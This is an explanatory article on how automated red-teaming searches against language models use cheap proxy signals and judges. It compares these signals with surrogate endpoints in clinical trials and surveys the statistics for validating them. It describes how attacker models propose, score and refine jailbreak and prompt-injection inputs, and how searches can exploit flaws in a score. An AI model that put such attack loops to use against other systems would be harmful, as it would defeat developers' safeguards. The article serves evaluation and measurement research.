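# When cheap proxy signals can be trusted to guide automated red-teaming searches

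## How automated red-teaming searches use cheap signals

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. The US standards institute, NIST, describes *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The system is usually a language model, and a failure is a reply or an action that its developer meant to prevent, such as giving instructions for a weapon or disclosing someone's private data.

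People still do much of this work by hand, but manual testing cannot cover the full range of situations a model may meet, as Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for red-teaming methods. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives much the same reason for training one model to attack others. In its test against the older model GPT-5.1, the automated attacker found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. But OpenAI has also noted that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that do not work.

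Automated red-teaming relies on a search, a procedure that proposes inputs to the model under test (the target model), scores its replies, and uses the scores to choose the next inputs. Carefully reading every reply would give the best scores, but a search produces too many replies for that. Most searches therefore use a proxy signal, a score that is easy to compute and stands in for a judgment of how harmful a reply is.

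### The search loop

Each round starts with a batch of proposed inputs, which may come from a second language model acting as the attacker or from small changes to inputs that scored well before. The search sends each input to the target model and scores the reply. It keeps the inputs with the best scores and builds the next batch from them. The rounds continue until the budget runs out or a score passes a set threshold. A more careful evaluator then examines what the search found, a step called confirmation.

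*Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) describes a complete loop of this kind that searches over whole conversations. At every turn, an attacking model proposes several ways to continue, the target model answers each, and the search carries on with the most promising few. A probe ranks the continuations using a weighted sum of the target model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it writes). The probe was fitted to predict how strongly the conversation will show the unwanted behaviour, now and in later turns. After the search, a separate language model scores every reply, and the highest score is the result of the audit.

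Other systems arrange the same steps differently. The attacker in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) tries each idea in a simulator, reads a full record of what the target did, and revises the idea, repeating this several times before committing to a final attack. In Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, language models score the finished conversations and human reviewers check the most worrying ones.

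### The judge and the criterion

The judge is the automated evaluator that decides whether a reply counts as harmful. It may be a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) or a language model given written instructions. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, found that some studies use only a list of refusal phrases.

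The judge's verdicts add up to the attack success rate, the figure that most studies report. Mazeika and colleagues define it, for one unwanted behaviour *y*, as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y), summed over i = 1, …, N

Here xᵢ is the i-th of N inputs, f(xᵢ) is the target model's reply to it, and c is 1 if the judge finds the behaviour in the reply and 0 otherwise. Many studies count harmful requests instead of inputs, and count a request as a success if any attempt at it works. If a search tries ten requests ten times each and succeeds once on every request, its success rate is 10% of attempts and 100% of requests. A single page can use both units. OpenAI's 84% is a share of scenarios, while the 0.05% failure rate it gives for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol is a share of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injection attacks (instructions planted to hijack a model).

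The formula has no term for harm itself, only the function c, which is the judge and approximates the criterion the tester cares about. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction between judge and criterion from measurement theory. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which the two give different results. Suppose an attack aims to get a chocolate-cake recipe from the target model, but the model replies with a woman's email address and phone number instead. A judge that reacts to anything improper marks this as a success. By the criterion it is a failure because the reply contains no recipe, even though the reply is bad for a different reason.

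A reply of this sort is a false win, meaning that the judge or signal counts it as a success although the behaviour sought did not occur. Liu and colleagues found false wins in their own system, which attacks the safeguards of financial-services chatbots and uses a large language model, Opus 4.8, as judge. They picked out 274 credited successes where the judge's written reasons hinted at some other misbehaviour. One author read them all and confirmed that every attack had missed its objective. Because the team deliberately selected suspicious cases, this count shows that such errors happen, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

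Finding errors like these requires a reference label, which is the most careful verdict available on a reply and normally comes from people applying a written criterion. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, labelled 600 replies this way. They counted a reply as a success if it gave specific and usable guidance toward the attacker's original goal, even if it began with an apology, and as a failure if it didn't, even if it began with "Sure". After every disagreement was rechecked, their automated judge matched the human labels on 89.0% of replies. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful replies as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

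Recall is the share of truly harmful replies that the judge flags, here 76.4%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are truly harmful, so it measures how far to trust a flag, and it depends heavily on how rare harm is. If half of 1,000 replies are harmful, the error rates above mean that the judge flags 382 harmful replies and about 12 harmless ones, for a precision of 97%. If only 100 of 100,000 replies from a robust target model are harmful, the judge flags 76 of those and some 2,300 harmless replies, and precision drops to about 3%. Precision might be higher in practice because plain refusals are easy to recognise, but a search discards those and keeps the replies that score well, including the judge's mistakes.

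### Why searches want cheap signals

Most of the red-teaming practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) trusted human judgement more than automated evaluation. But human judgement is slow. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people took just under a minute to give a verdict on model replies, and about six minutes when they also gave reasons. Those verdicts were about which reply people preferred, and deciding whether a technical answer would help an attacker probably takes longer.

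Reading every reply by hand would take too long, even at a minute each. Timm and colleagues had 1,500 attack variants to run against four models, and their first screen, which they kept small on purpose, used 40 harmful requests. That makes 240,000 replies, or 4,000 hours of reading, which is about two years of work for one person. The full set of 360 requests would have taken nine times as long. They used an automated judge throughout, and even so they ran the full set only on variants that had survived the smaller screens.

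Language-model judges are far cheaper than people, but their cost adds up when a search calls them repeatedly. One audit by Jao and Lampinen takes 96 replies from the target model. Ranking the conversations with a strong language model, at three calls per reply, would add 288 calls, whereas the probe reuses numbers the target model has already computed. Liu and colleagues measured a median of 3.6 seconds for a verdict from Opus 4.8 and 27 milliseconds for a small classifier run on their own machines, but the tasks differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

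The probe can also guide a search well. Across 18 unwanted behaviours and three sizes of target model, searches that ranked candidates with the probe scored, on average, within 0.05 of searches that ranked them with the language model, on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored 0.06 to 0.10 higher than searches that chose candidates at random. All these scores come from a judge, so the result is good evidence that the probe can replace a judge in the ranking step, but it doesn't show whether people would find the resulting conversations harmful.

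A careful verdict is also often a poor guide for a search because it is only a yes or no, and against a robust model the answer is nearly always no. Suppose one input in 10,000 works and the search tries 50 per round. In about 199 rounds out of 200, every input fails, and the search has no basis for preferring one over another. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with two existing methods that train an attacker on a success-or-failure reward. Against recent frontier models, every early attempt failed, so the attacker learned nothing and the success rate stayed at 0%. OpenAI describes the success signals in its browser-agent work as "sparse and delayed", which is one reason its attacker reads the full record of each simulated attempt.

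A graded score can guide the search even when every candidate fails. In the cake example, suppose one reply is a flat refusal and another declines to give the recipe but remarks that good cocoa matters more than sugar. A yes/no judge rejects both, but a graded score may rank the second slightly higher, which gives the search a direction. *Red-TTT* (2026), for instance, guides its search with the HarmBench classifier's confidence that a reply is harmful, so it can rank candidates before any of them succeeds. This helps only if replies with slightly higher scores really are closer to the harmful behaviour. If remarks about cocoa never lead to a recipe, the search can keep raising the score without getting closer to one.

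### Three jobs of a signal

A signal can guide a search, determine when it stops or which reply it keeps, or supply the final result. Errors in the signal cause different problems in each of these uses.

A signal that steers a search only has to put candidates in a useful order, so a score that is too high by the same amount everywhere does no harm. A false positive, a high score for a reply without the behaviour, misleads the search because later attempts build on it. Liu and colleagues use the scores to train the attacker, making attempts that beat the average for their objective more likely in later rounds, so one false positive can lead to many more. A malfunction can also be mistaken for a success, so they score an empty reply or an unreadable verdict as a failure and leave it out of training. *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for weaknesses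 in an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Adding partial credit to the reward either made the search stop exploring or yielded 18 false positives and no verified attacks.

When a signal used for steering gives a false negative, the search drops a promising line. Scattered misses matter little, since a similar candidate will probably come along soon. Systematic misses are worse. If a signal marks down every reply that contains a disclaimer, the search will avoid a whole class of harmful replies, and this won't be visible in the scores.

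When a search uses a signal to decide when to stop, a single false positive can end it with budget unspent, even though a little more effort might have found a real success. Using a signal to choose which reply to keep carries a similar risk, because a false success with a high score can displace a real one with a lower score. A false negative usually leads only to extra attempts, unless the search discards what it rejects. In the staged screening of Timm and colleagues, a working attack that fails the first small screen is never tested again, while a useless one that passes still has to go through two more tests.

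In the final report, false positives make the target model look weaker than it is, and false negatives make it look safer. False negatives can distort the results substantially even when the judge is fairly accurate. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a subject area. If their judge's errors were spread evenly across subject areas, an attack that truly worked on 90% of requests would be scored as succeeding on only about 69% and would not count as universal. In fact, the judge missed about a third of the successes in biology and a ninth in cybersecurity, but the overall effect is still an undercount. Timm and colleagues say that their testing may have found more working attacks than they counted.

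Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers reported results on the same metric their search had optimised, and warned that this invites gaming. If the search learns to exploit a flaw in the score, that flaw also affects the published success rate. *Red-TTT* comes close to using one signal for both, since it guides the search with a classifier's confidence and then applies a threshold to the same classifier's score to reach a verdict. Jao and Lampinen guide the search with a probe and report results from a separate judge. The separation is only partial, because they fitted the probe to a language-model judge's scores, and it may well have learned that judge's systematic errors.

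### Four kinds of signal

Four kinds of cheap signal come up again and again:

- Refusal phrases: the search looks for stock wording such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" and treats its absence as success.
- Reply length: a longer reply earns a higher score, on the grounds that refusals tend to be short.
- Output probability: the search measures how likely the target model is to produce a particular piece of text chosen in advance, often a compliant opening.
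- Classifier scores: a model trained to recognise harmful text gives each reply a number.

All four signals are related to harm in some way. The reply that gave a woman's phone number instead of a cake recipe shows how little that guarantees, because it contains no refusal phrase and a classifier for private data would score it highly. A signal may also sort ordinary replies quite well but fail once a search starts choosing inputs solely to raise it. For each signal, researchers need to know whether a search that raises it also finds more of the target behaviour, and how far the search can raise it before that stops being true. Doctors face the same question when they treat a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as heart rhythm that stands in for survival.

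## Heart-rhythm drugs and other substitute outcomes that misled medicine

Surrogate endpoints make clinical trials shorter and cheaper. Deaths and strokes can take years to accumulate, while a blood test or a scan may show an effect within weeks. Depending on the field and the definition, 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, according to the guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024). But a treatment can improve the surrogate and do nothing for patients, or harm them. The best-known example is a pair of heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats and more than doubled the death rate.

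### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

About 8% to 15% of people who survive a heart attack die within the next year, and half of those deaths are sudden, according to the trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Doctors presumed that arrhythmia, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm, caused the sudden deaths.

Heart monitors seemed to show which heart attack survivors were most at risk. Many survivors have early extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers, often without noticing. In *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?*, 26% of patients had ten or more extra beats an hour, and they were 2.6 times as likely to die within a year as the others. *Does the presence of complex ventricular premature complexes increase the risk* followed 1,739 men for five years. Among those whose extra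 beats came in runs or fell at a vulnerable point in the heartbeat, 25% died suddenly of coronary disease, compared with 6% of men who had no extra beats. Patients with frequent extra beats also tended to have weaker hearts, but the beats predicted death even after researchers adjusted for other risk factors.

Treatment seemed justified because an extra heartbeat could plausibly set off a fatal rhythm, and drugs could control about 90% of these arrhythmias. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, for life-threatening arrhythmias and for some milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors also gave them to patients without symptoms. The cardiologist Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, described vigorous marketing, with journal advertisements that played down the risk that the drugs themselves could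 cause arrhythmias. The manufacturers estimated that by April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs.

Nobody had shown that suppressing the extra beats kept people alive. Beta blockers reduced deaths after a heart attack, but they have many other effects, so their success was weak evidence for suppressing extra beats. Trials of other rhythm drugs had found no significant benefit, but most were small and did not select patients with frequent extra beats, so their results did not discredit the idea.

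To settle the question, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, first ran a pilot study of 500 patients. The pilot showed that doctors could recruit suitable patients, adjust their doses and keep them on treatment, but it was too small to measure an effect on deaths. The full trial started enrolling in June 1987. According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients needed at least six extra heartbeats an hour on a recording of 18 hours or more. They also needed an ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber expels with each beat) of at most 0.55, or at most 0.40 if their heart attack had happened at least 90 days earlier.

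Every patient then tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) while doctors looked for one that worked. To continue, a patient had to tolerate a drug that cut extra beats by at least 80% and runs of beats by at least 90%. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this stage and 1,727 had passed it. The investigators randomly assigned those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

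The trial was an unusually clean test of the surrogate because everyone in it, including the placebo group, had an arrhythmia that a drug had already suppressed. If the drugs then failed to save lives, failure to control the extra beats could not be the reason.

In April 1989 the trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) put the relative risk of death at 2.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. They stopped both drugs. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, published the final count, after an average of ten months of follow-up:

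| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

In the treated group, 8.3% of patients died, compared with 3.5% in the placebo group. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused most of the excess deaths. Non-fatal arrhythmias, fainting and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a trial that relied on these milder events would have missed the harm.

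Moricizine had shown no significant excess of deaths in 1989, so the investigators kept testing it. They stopped this test early too, in August 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine had died or suffered a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

It was unclear at the time why the drugs killed people. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that encainide or flecainide multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients whose heart attack had not left a Q wave, a characteristic mark on the electrocardiogram, but by only 1.7 in patients with that mark. This suggests that the drugs are more dangerous in heart muscle that is short of blood than in muscle that has already scarred. There were only 89 deaths in all, so this comparison between subgroups is weak evidence at best. The result is also specific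 to people who have had a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied it too readily to other heart conditions.

### Cholesterol, bone density and tumour growth

Torcetrapib was supposed to prevent heart attacks by raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol, which tends to be higher in people with less heart disease. It blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. Its main trial compared torcetrapib plus atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, with atorvastatin alone in 15,067 patients. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that HDL, the surrogate outcome, rose by 72.1%, from 49 to 83 milligrams per decilitre. Early studies had also found that the drug lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by up to 20%.

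In late 2006 Pfizer told investors that it was preparing to apply for approval of its drug torcetrapib. Within days the trial's safety board reported 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 among the rest, according to the medical news outlet Patient Care, and Pfizer halted the trial. These were interim figures, but they came from two groups of roughly 7,500 people each that differed only in whether they took the drug.

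Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, an obvious possible cause of the harm, but patients whose pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). The investigators also suspected a rise in aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, or some harm from blocking CETP itself. *Beyond Body Weight*, a later review, attributes the harm to side effects unrelated to cholesterol, including the changes in aldosterone and blood pressure. That may well be right, but the mortality finding makes it hard to accept that the rise in blood pressure alone was responsible.

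Sodium fluoride also improved a proxy measure, bone density, without reducing fractures. Women lose bone after menopause and break bones more easily, and fluoride stimulates new bone to form. DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* describes a trial in 202 women with osteoporosis, all of whom took calcium. Judged by bone density alone, fluoride would have looked very successful, with increases of 35% in the spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. But the fluoride group had 163 vertebral fractures compared with 136 on placebo, and 72 fractures elsewhere compared with 24.

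In cancer trials, the usual surrogate is progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. The FDA approved bevacizumab (Avastin) for breast cancer on this basis, then revoked the approval after further trials failed to show that patients lived longer. This failure was milder than that of the heart drugs, because bevacizumab did delay tumour growth. But patients had side effects without evidence that the delay would help them live longer.

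### Four ways a substitute fails

In 1996 DeMets and Thomas Fleming, also a biostatistician, described four ways a surrogate can mislead. Each involves a different relationship between the disease, the treatment, the surrogate and the outcome. A single drug can fail in more than one of these ways.

The disease may cause both the surrogate and the bad outcome, without either causing the other. Extra heartbeats may be an example. A badly damaged heart produces more of them and is also more likely to stop. If the extra beats don't cause the heart to stop, suppressing them removes a symptom and leaves the damage. This would explain why the drugs did not help, but not why they killed people, because removing a harmless symptom should not change the death rate.

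A surrogate can also capture only one of several causes of the outcome. Fractures depend on the internal structure of bone as well as its density, so a treatment that improves density alone may prevent fewer fractures than the scan would lead doctors to expect. Fluoride partly fits this pattern, but because fractures outside the spine tripled, it probably also damaged bone in a way that density scans don't detect.

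Sometimes a surrogate misses a real benefit because the treatment works in ways the surrogate doesn't measure. Checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, and their effects may last long after treatment. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) reports that progression-free survival appears to be insensitive to these longer-term effects. A surrogate can also miss a benefit if it is measured too early. In a trial of strict blood-sugar control in 1,441 people with diabetes, small defects in the blood vessels of the eye initially seemed to get worse. Over an average of six years, the same treatment reduced visual impairment and the need for laser surgery. If the researchers had judged the treatment by the early scans, they might have abandoned it.

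Finally, the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease process. If the later explanation is correct, torcetrapib is an example, because it raised HDL as intended but also disturbed hormones and salt balance. The heart-rhythm drugs are almost certainly examples too, because only harm from the drugs themselves can explain the extra deaths in a randomised trial. This is the most dangerous of the four, because the surrogate can look excellent while patients get worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

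These failures are hard to foresee from biology alone. Researchers had reasonable causal explanations for relying on extra heartbeats, HDL and bone density, but each explanation was incomplete. DeMets and colleagues therefore want both a thorough understanding of how the disease and the treatment work and an analysis of many completed trials that compares each treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on patients.

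### Surrogates that held up, and the ones regulators accept

Some surrogates have passed that test. Blood pressure is the standard example. Across trials of hypertension drugs, the effect on blood pressure has proved a valid guide to the effect on outcomes that matter to patients. DeMets and colleagues also accept "death or cancer recurrence" as a substitute for survival in trials of chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, provided the treatment is based on the drug fluorouracil. They add that condition because a surrogate validated for one class of drugs may fail for another, or even for a different drug in the same class.

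Checkpoint inhibitors show why the condition matters. Doctors often judge cancer drugs by the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Patients who respond do live longer than patients who don't, but DeMets and Fleming point out that a correlation like this doesn't make a measure a valid surrogate. In an analysis that DeMets and colleagues discuss, Ritchie and colleagues used 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors to test whether drugs with a larger effect on response also had a larger effect on survival. The correlation was 0.57, which leaves about two-thirds of the variation between trials unexplained. For progression-free survival it was 0.42. The confidence intervals are wide (0.23 to 0.89 and 0.04 to 0.81), so the true relationship could be fairly strong or close to zero.

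Drug regulators in the United States and Europe increasingly grant early approval on surrogate endpoints, before survival data are available. The bodies that advise health services on whether to pay for the drugs must then use the same incomplete evidence. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz (2024), in *Use of Surrogate Endpoints in Health Technology Assessment*, examined how well companies supported the surrogates in their cancer drug submissions to NICE, which makes these recommendations for England and Wales. They reviewed 47 appraisals published between February 2022 and May 2023 and found that 18 relied on surrogates, usually because too few patients had died for a survival analysis.

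Those 18 appraisals used 37 surrogates. Wheaton and Bujkiewicz found evidence from randomised trials for 11, observational evidence for 7, clinical opinion for 12 and no evidence for 7, so about half had no support beyond clinical opinion. Formal validation was therefore often missing 30 years after the heart-rhythm trial, even though NICE had guidance on how to do it. NICE still recommended 17 of the 18 treatments, two of them only through a special fund for cancer drugs. Those decisions may have been right, because a weakly supported surrogate can turn out to be accurate and NICE weighs other evidence too.

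Patients may not know about this uncertainty either. Under the guideline by Manyara and colleagues, researchers should state whether they told participants that a trial used a surrogate endpoint. The team could not find a published trial report that did this well to use as an example, so they adapted a passage from a trial protocol.

In untreated patients, the correlation between a measurement and an outcome depends on what normally changes the measurement. A treatment can change the measurement in a different way that leaves the outcome unchanged or makes it worse.

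## The statistical tests for a substitute outcome

Prentice's *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, published in *Statistics in Medicine* in April 1989, gave the first formal definition of a surrogate endpoint. Under this definition, a test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. Other authors in the same issue were less strict, asking for a measurement that tracks the true outcome closely and has a plausible biological link to it.

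### Prentice's criteria

Statisticians usually break the rule down into four conditions. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, and read P(T | Z) as the probability of the outcome given the treatment. In slightly simplified notation, the conditions in Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, are:

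- The treatment affects the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
- The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
- The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
- The surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The capture condition is the demanding one. It means that once you know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help you predict the outcome. To see why this matters, split the outcome by the level s of the surrogate:

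P(T | Z) = Σ P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z), summed over all levels s

Under the capture condition, the first factor is the same for every treatment, so a treatment can change the outcome only by moving patients from one level of the surrogate to another. Prentice worked with survival times and wrote the condition as λ(t; S(t), Z) = λ(t; S(t)), where λ is the death rate at time t among patients still alive and S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to that time.

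The heart-rhythm drugs violated this condition, since deaths rose even though the extra beats fell.

The condition also explains why a surrogate that works for one class of treatments may fail for another. Prentice noted that blood pressure is unlikely to capture how cholesterol drugs affect heart disease. Smoking histories might work for comparing two educational campaigns against lung cancer but would be useless for comparing two preventive drugs.

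The condition can be hard to meet even for one treatment, as Prentice showed with breast cancer screening. Researchers hoped to judge screening programmes by counting advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. For that to work, women without an advanced cancer must have the same risk of dying with or without screening, so the definition of "advanced" has to include nearly every dangerous tumour. Women with an advanced cancer must also have the same risk either way, so the definition has to exclude tumours that are less deadly when screening finds them. Widening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. A cut-off on a harmfulness score involves a similar trade-off. A low cut-off flags replies that range from mild to severe, so two attack methods may differ in how severe their flagged replies are, while a high one leaves many harmful replies unflagged.

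### Why the criteria are hard to establish

An ordinary significance test can confirm that a treatment affects the outcome or that the surrogate predicts it. The capture condition is different because it requires that no difference between treatment groups remain after adjusting for the surrogate, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that. A small trial will usually give a non-significant result whether or not the condition holds.

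Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, therefore proposed to estimate how much of the effect the surrogate explains. If β is the effect of the treatment on the outcome, and β′ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, then

proportion explained = 1 − β′/β

They tried this on a trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine in 3,806 men, which lasted 7.4 years on average. Of the men on the drug, 6.9% had a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease, compared with 8.8% on placebo. The drug's effect on the log odds was −0.261, and adjusting for cholesterol levels after one year reduced it to −0.131. Cholesterol therefore seemed to explain half of the benefit, but the 95% confidence interval for that proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91. Cholesterol may have explained as little as 7% of the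 benefit, and the upper limit makes no sense because a proportion can't exceed 1.

The interval was so wide because the drug's effect was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues calculated what a trial could show if a surrogate truly explained all of a treatment's effect. An effect four times its standard error is rare in medicine. With one that large, and other conditions like those of the cholesterol trial, researchers would have a 92% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of the effect, but only a 25% chance of showing that it explains at least three-quarters.

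A larger trial would narrow the interval but would not solve the problem of causation. Suppose a drug returns a blood marker to normal in most patients. Those whose marker stays abnormal despite the drug are probably sicker than placebo patients with an abnormal marker, so comparing the two groups at the same marker level is misleading. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that adjusting for a surrogate is not the same as controlling it experimentally, because other factors may influence both the surrogate and the outcome.

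A measurement with more than two levels can also mislead even when it meets the capture condition. Buyse and Molenberghs showed this with invented data for 500 patients in each group and a surrogate with three levels. The outcome occurs in 20%, 50% and 80% of patients at the three levels, whichever treatment they get, so the capture condition holds exactly. The treatment raises the share of patients at the top level from 30% to 50%, but it also raises the share at the bottom from 10% to 30%, so the outcome occurs in 56% of patients in both groups. Anyone who looked only at the top level would think the treatment had a large effect. A search could mislead in the same way if its operators reported only the share of replies with the highest score.

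Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about substitute outcomes. A large heart disease prevention trial had reduced blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, all well-established risk factors, but deaths had not fallen as expected.

### From one trial to many

Buyse and Molenberghs proposed two separate measures. The adjusted association is how strongly the surrogate and the outcome are associated among patients on the same treatment. The relative effect is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate.

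One example is a trial of interferon for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on an eye chart after six months, and the outcome was losing at least three lines after a year. The drug turned out to be harmful, multiplying the odds of the surrogate by 2.01 and the odds of the outcome by 1.93. Dividing the log of the second number by the log of the first gives a relative effect of about 0.94, close to the ideal value of 1. Patients who had lost at least two lines at six months had 19 times the odds of losing at least three by the end of the year, compared with patients who hadn't.

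This looks like an excellent surrogate, but one trial gives only one pair of effects. It can't show whether the next drug would have the same ratio. Buyse, Molenberghs and their colleagues later extended the method to many trials at once. For each trial i, they estimated the effect αᵢ on the surrogate and the effect βᵢ on the outcome, and then calculated

trial-level R² = Cov(α, β)² / (Var(α) × Var(β))

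The trial-level R² is the share of the variation between trials in drugs' effects on the outcome that can be predicted from their effects on the surrogate. It is 1 if a drug's effect on the surrogate exactly determines its effect on the outcome, and 0 if the two effects have no linear relationship. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, also describe an individual-level R², which measures the relationship between surrogate and outcome across patients.

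A surrogate can score well on individual-level association and badly on trial-level association. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that individual-level associations are often quite large, while trial-level ones often fall short of the thresholds for approval. US regulators have not published an official threshold. One team that submitted evidence on a surrogate for blood cancer set its own, requiring at least one of two estimates of trial-level R² to exceed 0.8 and neither to be below 0.7. Tumour response in the checkpoint inhibitor trials, with an R² of about 0.32, falls far short of that standard.

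The estimate of R² is also unreliable when there are few trials. Ge and colleagues simulated sets of 10 to 30 trials with known R². A standard estimate averaged about 0.70 when the true value was 0.95 and about 0.39 when it was 0.30, so it tended to make good surrogates look worse than they were and poor ones look better.

### The surrogate paradox

Simple arithmetic can produce the surrogate paradox, in which patients get worse as the surrogate improves. In this invented trial, a drug is supposed to bring a blood marker back to normal:

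| | Placebo (1,000 patients) | Drug (1,000 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal marker | 400 patients, 40 deaths (10%) | 700 patients, 140 deaths (20%) |
| Abnormal marker | 600 patients, 180 deaths (30%) | 300 patients, 120 deaths (40%) |
| All patients | 220 deaths (22%) | 260 deaths (26%) |

The drug raises the number of patients with a normal marker from 400 to 700, and in both groups a normal marker goes with a lower risk of death. If the drug worked only through the marker, 160 of the patients taking it would die. But it also raises each patient's risk of death by ten percentage points, whatever their marker level, so 260 die.

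Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, warn that the surrogate paradox can occur whichever method researchers used to validate the surrogate. Researchers validate it on completed studies, but the risk arises in a new study that measures only the surrogate. Their method estimates how the outcome depends on the surrogate in each past study and how much that relationship varies between studies. It then simulates many plausible relationships for the new study and counts how often the treatment does more harm than good. The method still assumes that the new study resembles the past ones, at least in how far its relationship may depart from the average.

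A simpler safeguard is to require a large effect on the surrogate. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets researchers predict a benefit on the true outcome at a chosen level of confidence. A modest effect is enough when past trials show a close relationship between effects on the surrogate and effects on the true outcome, but when the relationship is loose, the threshold may be larger than any drug can achieve.

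Principal stratification instead considers what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment. Every patient has two potential surrogate values, one with the drug and one without. If the surrogate is good, the drug should have little or no effect on the outcomes of patients whose two values would be the same. But each patient gets only one of the treatments, so nobody can see both values (Wolfson and Henn, 2014, *Hard, harder, hardest*). Researchers can identify these patients only with strong assumptions that they usually can't test.

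### Applying the tests to a search

These ideas carry over to red-teaming fairly directly:

| Clinical trial | Automated search |
|---|---|
| Patient | Reply from the target model |
| Treatment | Change of attack method |
| Trial | Search run, compared with a baseline run |
| Surrogate endpoint | Proxy signal |
| Survival | Reference label |
| Individual-level association | Reply-level association |
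| Trial-level association | Run-level association |

Reply-level association is how well the proxy signal predicts the reference label across individual replies. Run-level association is how well a change in the signal predicts a change in real harm across whole searches, methods or models. A study that compares a judge with human labels on a fixed set of replies measures only the reply-level association. Researchers need the run-level association to tell whether a new attack method's higher score means it finds more real harm.

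Comparing two attack methods only makes sense if the same outcome is counted for both. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The paper used the best of 392 replies to each request for its own method, but only one reply for the rival. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success.

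Some of this testing is easier in a search than in a trial, because a tester can try both attack methods on the same model with the same harmful request, starting afresh each time. If the model's replies are deterministic, this gives both potential values needed for principal stratification. If the replies vary randomly, the tester can repeat each attempt and compare the two distributions. A search also takes hours or days, while a trial takes years, so a laboratory can run dozens of searches.

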